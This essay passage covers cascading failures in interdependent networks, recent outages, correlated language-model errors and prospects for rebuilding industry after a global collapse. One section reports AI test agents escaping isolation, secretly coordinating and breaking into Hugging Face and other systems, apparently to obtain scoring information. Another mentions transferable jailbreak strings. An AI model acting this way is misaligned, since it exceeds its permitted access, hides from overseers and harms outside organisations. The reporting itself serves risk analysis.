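| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | none |
| 30% | 9% | none |
| 25% | none | none |

A single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it fails completely, while the pair fails after losing about 39%. Someone who watched the pair decline from 84% to 37% would have little reason to expect the next small loss to cause complete failure.

Enough backups can turn this abrupt collapse into a gradual decline. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews a version in which only some nodes need a partner, because others have a backup such as an emergency power supply. When 80% of the nodes depended on the other network, the pair still collapsed abruptly. When 10% did, it declined gradually, much as a single network would. A backup therefore protects other users as well as its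 owner.

The model leaves out distance, the load on each line and, most importantly, repair. Havlin and colleagues illustrate it with a map of Italy, which had a national blackout on 28 September 2003. In their simulation, the loss of one power station spreads to more than half the system. The simulation does not reconstruct the actual blackout, which investigators traced to a line in Switzerland that discharged to a tree, after which other lines overloaded. Most Italians had power again by that evening.

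### Four large failures since 2024

| Failure | Extent | Cause | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | about 8.5 million Windows computers | faulty update to security software | most computers within about a week |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | mainland Spain and Portugal | rising voltage made power plants disconnect | about 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | services worldwide that used its data centres in northern Virginia | automated software deleted a database's internet address | about 15 hours |
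| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | e-mail users worldwide | hidden defect in overloaded servers | almost 24 hours |

The CrowdStrike failure was the clearest case of many systems failing from one shared cause. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed whenever they started, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers failed, but the disruption was far larger than that share suggests because a disproportionate number belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

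The Iberian blackout was a cascade. According to the European grid operators' expert panel, high voltage caused some power plants to disconnect. The voltage then rose further, so more plants disconnected, and the whole peninsula lost power within seconds.

At Amazon, one automated program applied an outdated list of addresses for a database service, and another deleted the list as obsolete. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. By then, a system that starts new virtual servers had a backlog it could not clear, and restoring full service took another half-day.

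Microsoft's failure lasted longer and combined both mechanisms. In July 2026 the company began installing a fix on the gateway servers that connect users to its e-mail service, Exchange Online. The fix contained a defect that had no visible effect for more than three months. Microsoft's tests had missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. On 12 November three ordinary conditions coincided: reduced server capacity, extra traffic from Microsoft's Teams service and peak demand in North America (Microsoft, 2026). Some servers stopped responding, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to others, and those stopped too. More than 80% were unresponsive in less than two hours.

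The extra traffic came from a safety measure. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that services can switch when one has trouble, and Teams had switched about 15 hours earlier. A backup that takes over a failed system's work can fail too if it has a hidden flaw or too little capacity.

Repair was slow partly because users kept trying to connect, and the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* describes how engineers repaired the servers in groups, taking each server through five steps that included two restarts. The same article reports that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and no sign that a cyberattack or AI tools had caused the outage.

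British police forces could not receive online crime reports and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reading Microsoft e-mail also returned errors. The police told people with urgent problems to telephone, which worked because the telephone network did not depend on Exchange.

None of the four failures required an attacker or advanced AI. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) likewise attributes the year's major cloud failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. These cases support the claim that a shock can reach many places at once, but they provide little evidence about whether AI makes this more likely.

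### Restarting a grid without outside power

A power station usually needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans and control room have to be running before its generators can produce any. After a total blackout, operators therefore have to restart the grid without power from outside it, which is called a black start.

After a widespread blackout, grid operators begin with a few stations that can start on their own, such as a hydroelectric dam with a diesel generator to open its gates. The dam energizes a line to a larger station, which uses the power to start its own equipment. Operators then reconnect customers in small groups, because supply and demand have to stay almost equal. If they connect too much demand at once, the frequency of the current drops and the generators disconnect again. Operators may restore power to several separate areas this way, then join them once they can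 match their frequency and timing.

In April 2025 Spain and Portugal used hydroelectric stations in this way, but Spain also received power through its lines to France and Morocco. Those lines had disconnected during the blackout, but neither the French nor the Moroccan grid collapsed. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spanish operators would have had to rely on their own black-start stations, and restoring power would probably have taken longer.

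Operators restarting the grid also need communications, and many phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours. If the restart takes too long, operators may lose the telephones they need to finish it, which is a practical example of the dependence in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. Grid companies reduce this risk with their own communication lines and backup power.

### When AI models make the same mistakes

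*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes failures of a single widely used AI model from failures that several models share. A hospital can protect itself against the first kind by keeping a second supplier's model in reserve, but this helps less if both models fail on the same cases.

There is some evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had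 built them.

When one model checks another, more errors get through if the two tend to be wrong in the same cases. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and those errors get through. If the checker is wrong in half of the cases where the first model is wrong, errors get through in 5% of cases.

Attackers can exploit shared weaknesses too. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made openly available models ignore their safety training. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models that the researchers had not used to develop them.

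Neither study shows that different models would fail at the same moment. Wrong answers on a test are spread over many questions, and a company can often notice and correct them one at a time. More accurate models also make fewer errors in total. In the simulated investment fund, copies of one language model even disagreed when given the same information. A worldwide failure would need something to trigger the shared weakness everywhere at once, such as a faulty update, a news event that all the models misread, or an attack.

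### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through shared internal software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently looking for information about how the test was scored.

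The attack on Hugging Face's main systems began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access about two days later, on 13 July, and disclosed the attack on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI was running them. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the attack began, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

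OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool warned of suspicious activity, but the staff on duty let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July OpenAI rebuilt the shared software after an outage and unintentionally erased the message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

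The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, Axios reports. They also reached systems at two other outside services and broke into part of OpenAI's own network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and keys. They found no tampering with public models or published software. Such tampering could have turned one break-in into a common-mode failure, because developers everywhere download those files.

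Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. In effect, several suppliers' products had failed for the same reason, and a different kind of fallback allowed the investigation to continue.

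It is unclear how much the defenders did to end the attack, because many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. METR's inquiry was also short, with three investigators at OpenAI for a total of six days, and it relied on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the records. The basic facts are still well supported, because the attacker's and the victim's accounts largely agree. They show that AI agents can cross from one organization into several others without human direction, but not that agents can shut down a power grid or prevent its repair.

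Official assessments had been more cautious. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The July attack makes the National Cyber Security Centre's forecast look too slow. OpenAI now expects many other companies' models, including openly available ones, to soon have similar capabilities, which would make them available to people with worse intentions.

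### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will grow more dependent on each other until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which humanity eventually invents a technology that destroys civilization by default. In Manheim's version, the danger comes from how inventions accumulate, even if each one is useful and harmless on its own.

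He begins with a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

Suppose a system fails if any one of its parts fails, and each part has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If failures are independent, a system with ten parts has about a 10% chance of failing that year, and one with 100 parts has a 63% chance. Giving each of the 100 parts a backup with the same chance of failure lowers the system's chance to 1%, provided the backups also fail independently. If one in ten failures disables a part and its backup together, the chance is about 10%. So adding parts need not make a system fragile, but shared flaws can undo much of the protection that backups provide.

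Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once needed a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours if it lost one of them. A modern farm may need satellites, microchips and remote servers, and its neighbours need the same ones. He also describes carmakers that had tried to protect their paint supply by buying from several companies. In 2011 they found that all of these suppliers bought a pigment from one Japanese factory, which the tsunami had closed.

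The hypothesis makes three assumptions about technology: new technology will keep trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, growth won't make resources so abundant that everyone can afford ample backups, and weaknesses will remain hard to find. Manheim says the hypothesis fails if any of these is false. Fragility leads to collapse only if three more conditions hold: people can't return to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and the failures that do occur spread or happen at the same time.

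The condition about spreading has the best support, including the four failures above. Hidden weaknesses also exist, as Microsoft's dormant defect shows, though AI that finds software flaws might make them easier to discover. Economics gives some reason to expect too few backups, because a company that fails can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure costs its customers far more. It therefore spends less on resilience than would be best for society. But governments can require backups, as they require banks to hold capital.

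The evidence that failures are rare is weaker. Financial Express cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026, and 62 since the start of 2020. Frequent failures are harmful, but they reveal weaknesses while the damage is still limited. Manheim himself argues that moderate investment in safety could be dangerous if it makes failures less frequent without removing the worst ones.

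Everyday reliability has not clearly declined either. Excluding major events such as hurricanes, the average American electricity customer lost power for about two hours a year throughout the decade from 2013, even as the grid became more dependent on computers. This is weak evidence about rare disasters, but it is evidence against the idea that more technology always means more failures.

People's ability to return to simpler systems varies widely. Police could ask the public to telephone when e-mail failed, but a farmer whose computer-controlled irrigation stops may no longer own manual equipment. Manheim's claim that fragility will grow until collapse is almost certain depends on people losing such alternatives in every system that could keep a society going, but his examples come from only some of those systems.

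The claim that collapse is nearly certain also depends on a very long future, in which even a small constant chance of collapse adds up. But if the chance were 1% in the first century and halved in each later one, the total would never exceed 2%. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the danger persists or grows faster than people learn to reduce it. Manheim gives reasons why it might, but doesn't estimate the trend.

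### How connections carry help

A connection that spreads failures can also bring power, spare parts and skilled workers. Texas's main electricity grid has only weak links to the rest of the United States, so it could import little power when a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies in February 2021. More than 4.5 million homes lost power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. El Paso, a Texan city on the much larger western grid, had few outages, partly because of that connection and partly because it had protected its power plants against cold after an earlier storm.

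In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2012), Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and Elizabeth Leicht modelled two networks that could pass excess load to each other. Large cascades were least likely in their model when the networks shared an intermediate number of links. A few links reduced the risk because each network could absorb some of the other's excess load, but too many increased it, partly because each network also took on the other's overloads.

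Engineers can sometimes stop a failure from spreading and still have the connection for recovery by building links that disconnect automatically when a failure occurs and reconnect for the repair, as the lines between France and Spain did in 2025. Software companies also limit failures by installing an update on a few computers before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike had not done this with the update that failed in 2024, and it introduced staged releases for such updates afterwards.

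The four large failures all ended within hours or days because the people who fixed them were largely unaffected. CrowdStrike's engineers could write repair instructions while their customers' computers were down, and technicians could follow them with ordinary tools. These cases are good evidence that people can recover quickly from failures of software and control systems, but weaker evidence about failures that also damage equipment or disable the people who repair it.

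### When repairs might fail

Physical damage takes longer to repair than faulty software. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's electricity grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. A study for the island's government estimated almost 3,000 excess deaths in roughly the five months after the storm. Puerto Rico recovered slowly even though the mainland United States could send crews, money and equipment.

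When a failure spreads to more countries, recovery can take longer even if no country suffers more damage, because they must share the supply of replacement parts. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for long-distance lines, are especially hard to replace. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and by 2025 American buyers often had to wait more than two years. Suppose a country loses 300, has 30 spares and can buy 90 a year. Replacing them all will take three years, though engineers can restore the most important lines first. If three countries each have the same losses and spares but must share those 90 a year, it will take nine years.

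Repairs can also stall when engineers need the failed system to make them. In October 2021 a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. The failure also disabled the tools that engineers would normally have used to fix it, so they had to go to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. They still restored service in about seven hours because they could work on the machines in person.

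An attacker may strike again after each repair or hit several backups at once. In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Connection failures remained high for several days. Some of the year's longest outages were deliberate shutdowns. Iran's government cut off nearly all internet traffic on 28 February, and most of the block was still in place in late April. Engineers could have restored access at any time, but the government did not want them to.

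Cloudflare also reports that Cuba's national grid collapsed three times in the first quarter of 2026. The grid fails because the country's power stations are old and often short of fuel, and restarting it fixes neither problem. A society in this position may have electricity again within days but still be unable to regain a reliable supply.

Repairers would lose the means to end an outage only if repairs took longer than stocks of food, fuel, medicine and spare parts lasted, and no unharmed region could replenish them. Hospital generators, for example, often have fuel for only a few days. A long repair is expensive and dangerous but still possible if deliveries continue. If fuel runs out in every region, grid workers have to find food and water before they can make repairs, and the factories that make transformers have no electricity.

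## Whether industrial society could be rebuilt after a global collapse

The modern argument's fourth and fifth premises concern a world where people have lost their fallbacks and nobody can send help. Suppose a shock stops industry everywhere and kills 99% of people. About 80 million would survive, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, according to A Happier World, a video channel that summarized the collapse chapter of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so this case has no direct historical test. Recovery here means regaining the capacity for industry and science, however long that takes.

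### Food and skills in the first years

Survivors would first live on what the dead left behind. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez, who has studied this question for several institutes, estimates that if half of humanity died, stored food would last the other half a couple of weeks at most. Two weeks of food for 4 billion people would last 80 million people almost two years. A higher death toll gives each survivor more time but leaves fewer people who know how to farm or repair a pump.

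Survivors would have to farm without diesel, pesticides or factory-made fertilizer. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Mörsdorf et al., 2024) estimates how far harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if industry stopped worldwide. Yields per hectare would drop by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining supplies, and by 35 to 48% once these ran out. Losses of that size would cause mass starvation among 8 billion people, but a population of 80 million would have plenty of land. Its harvests would be limited by labour, because each family could farm only what it could plough and harvest without machines.

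Seeds are a smaller problem. Many commercial crops are hybrids, whose saved seeds grow into uneven and less productive plants, but seed banks and many small farmers keep varieties that breed true. In 2015 scientists who had lost access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war withdrew duplicates from the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, and used them to start new collections.

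About two billion people live by subsistence farming today, so basic farming skills are far more common than city dwellers might think. Rodriguez also points out that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. For example, brain surgeons are rare, but many people know that germs cause disease. During the war in Bosnia, civilians built floating river generators from car parts.

She expects almost any disaster that leaves survivors to affect some places much less than others. New Zealanders, for example, might be able to fish and grow potatoes through a nuclear winter, the years of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause. If so, their country would remain relatively unharmed, though it might have no ships or fuel to spare for anyone else.

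The population could recover within a few centuries. If it fell by 99% and then grew at 2.2% a year, the highest rate the world has ever reached, it would regain its old level in about 210 years. At the rate Rodriguez assumes for farmers, almost 1% a year, it would take about 480 years. Even that slower rate is optimistic if disease persists, as plague did in England after the Black Death.

### What the ruins would supply

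Survivors would not have to repeat all the work of their ancestors. Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a popular guide to rebuilding civilization. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that although miners have already dug up the world's most accessible metal ores, survivors could reuse the metal. Even the badly rusted frame of a skyscraper would be a very rich ore a thousand years from now, he said, and blacksmiths could work it with seventeenth-century techniques.

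Survivors could also learn from machines left in the ruins. An abandoned car, for example, shows how a piston turns a crank. Lathes need an accurate lead screw, the long threaded rod that guides the cutting tool. According to a draft that Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020, it took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to develop one. Survivors who found one could use it to cut many more.

Books would probably survive too. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries. That figure includes libraries in those countries' damp towns, so a dry climate would fully protect fewer than 80,000.

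Dartnell thinks ordinary libraries are badly arranged for beginners, because their books explain how people make things now and assume all the tools of an industrial society. Survivors would need a series of manageable steps. One such step is making glass, which he did in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. Someone who could make glass and knew about germs could grind a lens and build a microscope. The Romans could have built one 2,000 years ago if they had known how.

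But examples and instructions are sometimes not enough to preserve or revive a skill. Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make anything comparable. People on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu stopped making seaworthy canoes and then could not leave. One explanation, which Rodriguez takes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, is that most pupils never become quite as good as their teacher, so a craft improves only if enough people learn it for a few to surpass the teacher. In a small, isolated group, the skill can get worse with each generation.

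Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* describes how the designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted the ore and made the plastic himself, and the toaster worked for thirty seconds. A town could probably do better than one man working alone, but the experiment shows how much even a cheap product depends on other people's skills.

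### Energy and a warmer climate

Survivors would need a lot of heat to smelt metal, fire bricks and make cement. Britain's industrial revolution got much of its heat from coal, and people have since burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. A Happier World, following MacAskill, warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize again if this coal ran out. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an EA Forum post, treats easily accessible fossil fuels as a one-time supply that people have already used up.

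A shortage of coal is not yet a strong reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild industry. Dartnell says there is plenty left that they could dig from open pits, though he expects them to struggle to find oil. Rodriguez gives the example of one surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. A coal shortage would be a stronger reason for doubt if the collapse happened a century or two from now, or if the survivors lived far from a mine and could not transport what they needed.

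In a 2015 essay, Dartnell asked whether people could still build an industrial society if the coal were gone. His answer, as quoted by Long Now, was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult." The best substitute for coal as a source of heat is wood, or charcoal, which Brazilian steelmakers still use. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) that an acre of woodland supplies about as much heat each year as one ton of coal. Replacing the 50 million tons that Britain mined in 1850 would have taken 50 million acres of woodland, almost nine tenths of the country. Charcoal would have required even more land, because making it wastes more than half of the wood's energy.

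After a collapse, forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a few decades and provide more wood than 80 million people could use. But a large ironworks running on charcoal would have to collect wood from a wide area, whereas it could get coal from a single mine. Charcoal could therefore support many small workshops more easily than a few industrial cities. As the population grew, people would again have to choose between using land for crops and for wood, as the English did in the sixteenth century.

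Electricity is easier to make than industrial heat. In a test that Rodriguez cites, a traditional windmill fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. By her figures, that would cover all the energy an average European uses, or a little over half of what an average American uses. Existing solar panels would work for some decades, but new ones need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. Dartnell suggests using mirrors to boil water for a steam turbine instead.

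A warmer climate could be a more lasting obstacle, because people began farming only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes MacAskill's argument that even severe warming is unlikely to cause a collapse directly. He expects warming to harm farming in the tropics, but to leave temperate regions relatively unharmed and make frozen land in the far north usable. These regions could also feed the survivors of a collapse caused by something else.

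Rodriguez worries about more extreme warming. If farming became much harder than it was for the first farmers, it might stay that way for hundreds of thousands of years, until temperatures fell again. This would be a lasting reason for recovery to fail, as premise 5 requires. But a collapse would also stop most industrial emissions, and climate models generally predict little further warming once carbon dioxide emissions end. Extreme warming is therefore most likely if people burn far more fossil fuel before the collapse, which would also use up the surface coal.

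### Estimates of the time and the odds

Rodriguez first estimates how long an industrial revolution might take if history ran again from the beginning of farming. She treats it as a random event with the same chance of happening each year. Her main estimate is an average of 10,000 years, close to what it actually took. Her pessimistic estimate of 90,000 years assumes that only one history in ten would have industrialized as early as ours did. She then estimates how much faster or slower rebuilding would be because of what survivors inherit.

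| Influence on rebuilding | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 2.7, and multiplying the high ones gives 90. Dividing the average waiting times by these products suggests that rebuilding would take about 100 to 3,700 years in the main case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one. These ranges don't include chance variation in the wait.

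She compares these times with the risk that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other natural disaster kills everyone first. From how long the genus *Homo* has survived, researchers have estimated that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year. The chance of lasting T years at that rate is

e^(−T/870,000)

which is 99.99% for 100 years and about 96% for 33,000 years. The draft gives a range of 97% to 99.99% as the chance of recovery. It also tries a much higher rate, 1 in 14,000, and gives 32% as the lowest result, but the same formula gives about 9% for 33,000 years. That rate is a cautious upper limit based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone, so 9% is far too pessimistic as a best guess.

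Institutions and values have by far the largest effect on the speed of rebuilding, and Rodriguez calls her figure for them very speculative. Without it, the multipliers would range from about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could be slower than the first time. In the worst case, it would take about 165,000 years, but humanity would have an 83% chance of surviving that long at the lower extinction rate. The formula gives a high chance of recovery for almost any plausible delay because natural extinction is so rare.

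These results depend on the assumption that nothing except natural extinction can stop recovery. If there is a 20% chance that the climate, a lack of fuel or some unknown obstacle keeps every group of survivors from industrializing, the chance of recovery is at most 80%, however rare asteroid impacts are. A figure of 97% is therefore better evidence that survivors would have plenty of time to rebuild than that they would succeed.

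Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after writing it and warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had estimated, mostly because of extreme climate change, but she did not give a new figure.

Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates about 5,000 years for hunter-gatherers to build a modern industrial society, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up three stages:

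- **From foraging to farming: about 2,000 years.** A review of early agriculture in the Near East found that this was roughly how long people took to get from first attempts to established farming. Jehn also uses the longest of Riris and colleagues' population downturns, but these measure how long populations stayed low, which is weak evidence about how long it takes to develop farming.
- **From farming to a complex pre-industrial state: about 2,500 years.** This is the typical growth period in 23 regional histories.
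- **From a pre-industrial to an industrial society: about 500 years.** Jehn dates the start of this change from around 1500, when the share of Europeans working on farms began to fall. China later made much of the same change in 50 years, but it could copy countries that had already industrialized.

The range applies only if conditions are good. Jehn doubts that people would quickly take up farming again in a very different climate, and is unsure whether they would industrialize without easily accessible coal. He thinks a return to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years is likely if the collapse has not ruined the environment, but considers further recovery quite uncertain.

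The two estimates overlap, though they start from different assumptions. Rodriguez expects survivors to return to farming within years, because they would have seeds and know what farming is. Jehn's last two stages alone would take about 3,000 years, which is within Rodriguez's range. But both estimates rely on a history with only one industrial revolution, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Song China made large amounts of iron and used water-powered textile machines in the eleventh century, and historians disagree about whether it could have industrialized. If it came close, people could probably industrialize again, but if Britain was extraordinarily lucky, it could take them much longer.

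### Why a modern collapse could be worse

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many past collapses harmed rulers more than ordinary people, who could stop paying taxes and go on farming. But he expects a modern collapse to be much worse, partly because most people in rich countries no longer know how to feed themselves and depend on a global system for nearly everything. Leaders fighting over what remains would also have nuclear weapons, and the threats that could cause a collapse, such as climate change, are larger than before.

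His point about dependence is strong evidence for premise 4, at least in rich countries. If deliveries stopped, millions of people in a city could not move to the countryside and learn to farm before they starved. But rural people in poorer countries have kept many of the skills that city dwellers have lost. Losing the fertilizer, tools and medicine they buy would make their lives harder and could shrink their harvests, but they would still know how to grow food.

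Weapons could make a partial collapse worse, and wars might repeatedly destroy what survivors had rebuilt. But the danger from existing nuclear warheads would decline with time. Most modern warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half every 12 years, and without industry to replace it, many would stop working as designed within a few decades. Kemp's case therefore gives good reason to expect more deaths and a slower recovery. To show that the loss would be permanent, Kemp would need to identify an obstacle that would last for thousands of years and affect every surviving group.

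Haydn Belfield, another researcher on global catastrophes, is more optimistic in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). In a comment on the post by A Happier World, he summarizes his view that an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

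### Collapsing more than once

A rebuilt industrial society could collapse again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining just enough technology for a civilization to cause its own collapse, so recovery in this sense returns people to the same danger.

Let a be the chance that an industrial society reaches lasting safety before it collapses, and q the chance that survivors rebuild after each collapse. The chance of ever reaching safety is

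a + (1 − a)qa + (1 − a)²q²a + … = a/(1 − (1 − a)q)

Suppose each industrial society has a 10% chance of reaching safety before it collapses. If the chance of rebuilding after each collapse is 97%, the chance of ever reaching safety is about 79%. With an 80% chance of rebuilding, that falls to about 36%, because each collapse brings a new risk of permanent failure. The chance of reaching safety is lower still if each society uses up resources that the next one needs. If the chance of rebuilding starts at 80% and halves after each collapse, the chance of ever reaching safety is about 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why a good chance of recovering once may not be enough.

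In the 2026 paper *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Celia Blanco and colleagues simulated ten possible futures for humanity. They ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years, according to Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?*. Civilization was technologically active 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. It never collapsed in two scenarios, while in others it collapsed and recovered several times. The results depended most on how fast people used up resources and how much they recovered after a collapse.

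The simulation assumes what share of technology people regain, so it can't show whether real survivors would regain it. Its results are more useful for deciding what to protect. If resource use is as important as it is in the simulation, conserving resources may help as much as preventing disasters, as Blanco and colleagues suggest.

### What dependence on AI would change

AI could make recovery from a collapse harder by giving people less reason beforehand to practise skills they would need without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was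 introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

Students who rely on AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost a thousand Turkish high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm, so the effect depends partly on how people design and use AI.

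Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, though they rarely did so, but many had trouble keeping track of their position or recognizing a failed instrument. If other work is similar, people who rarely practice a craft may keep the manual skills but lose some of the judgment it needs.

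These studies support premise 4 only for particular skills, and over months or years rather than generations. None of them measures whether a society could rebuild its industry. The greater loss of skills would come if firms stopped hiring beginners while experienced workers retired. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, half of the trained workers would have retired after 20 years, and all after 40.

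Knowledge could also disappear if it existed only in machines. An AI system might adjust a factory's equipment and keep the records on a remote server. If both the system and the server stopped working, engineers would have the equipment but not the settings, and might need years of experiments to find them again. Printing the settings would prevent much of this loss and cost very little.

AI could also help survivors relearn what they had lost. Companies already publish models that people can run without the internet. A fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, fits in about 4 gigabytes if each parameter takes up half a byte. A laptop powered by a solar panel could run it. The model could explain a manual in the reader's own language and suggest which step to try first. Dartnell finds this kind of help missing from libraries.

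Such a model would be useful for decades at most, because laptops fail and survivors could not make new chips until they had rebuilt most of modern industry. It would also make mistakes, and those about medicine or explosives could kill people. Its best use would be to train the first generation and help them write reliable instructions on paper, which needs no electricity and can outlast any existing computer.

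### Preparing for a collapse

Preparation for the first years mostly concerns food. In a 2022 *Nature Food* study, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause more than 5 billion deaths from famine. Researchers have looked for resilient foods, which people could produce with much less sunlight. In *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (2024), Jehn and colleagues estimated that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food demand. Much of the seaweed would be used for animal feed and biofuel, because people can eat only limited amounts of it.

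That plan needs rope, boats and working factories, so it would be most useful if industry survived the war. Such resilient foods could prevent a global disaster from becoming a collapse, but they would do less for survivors who had already lost their industry. Those people would need hand tools, seeds and local instructions.

Keeping surface coal in the ground would help the survivors of a much later collapse. *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* discusses proposals to buy mines and leave them unused, but reports John Halstead's objection that this would be extremely expensive. Policies that replace coal with cleaner energy would preserve some of the same coal and limit warming, so the case for them does not depend on the small chance of a collapse.

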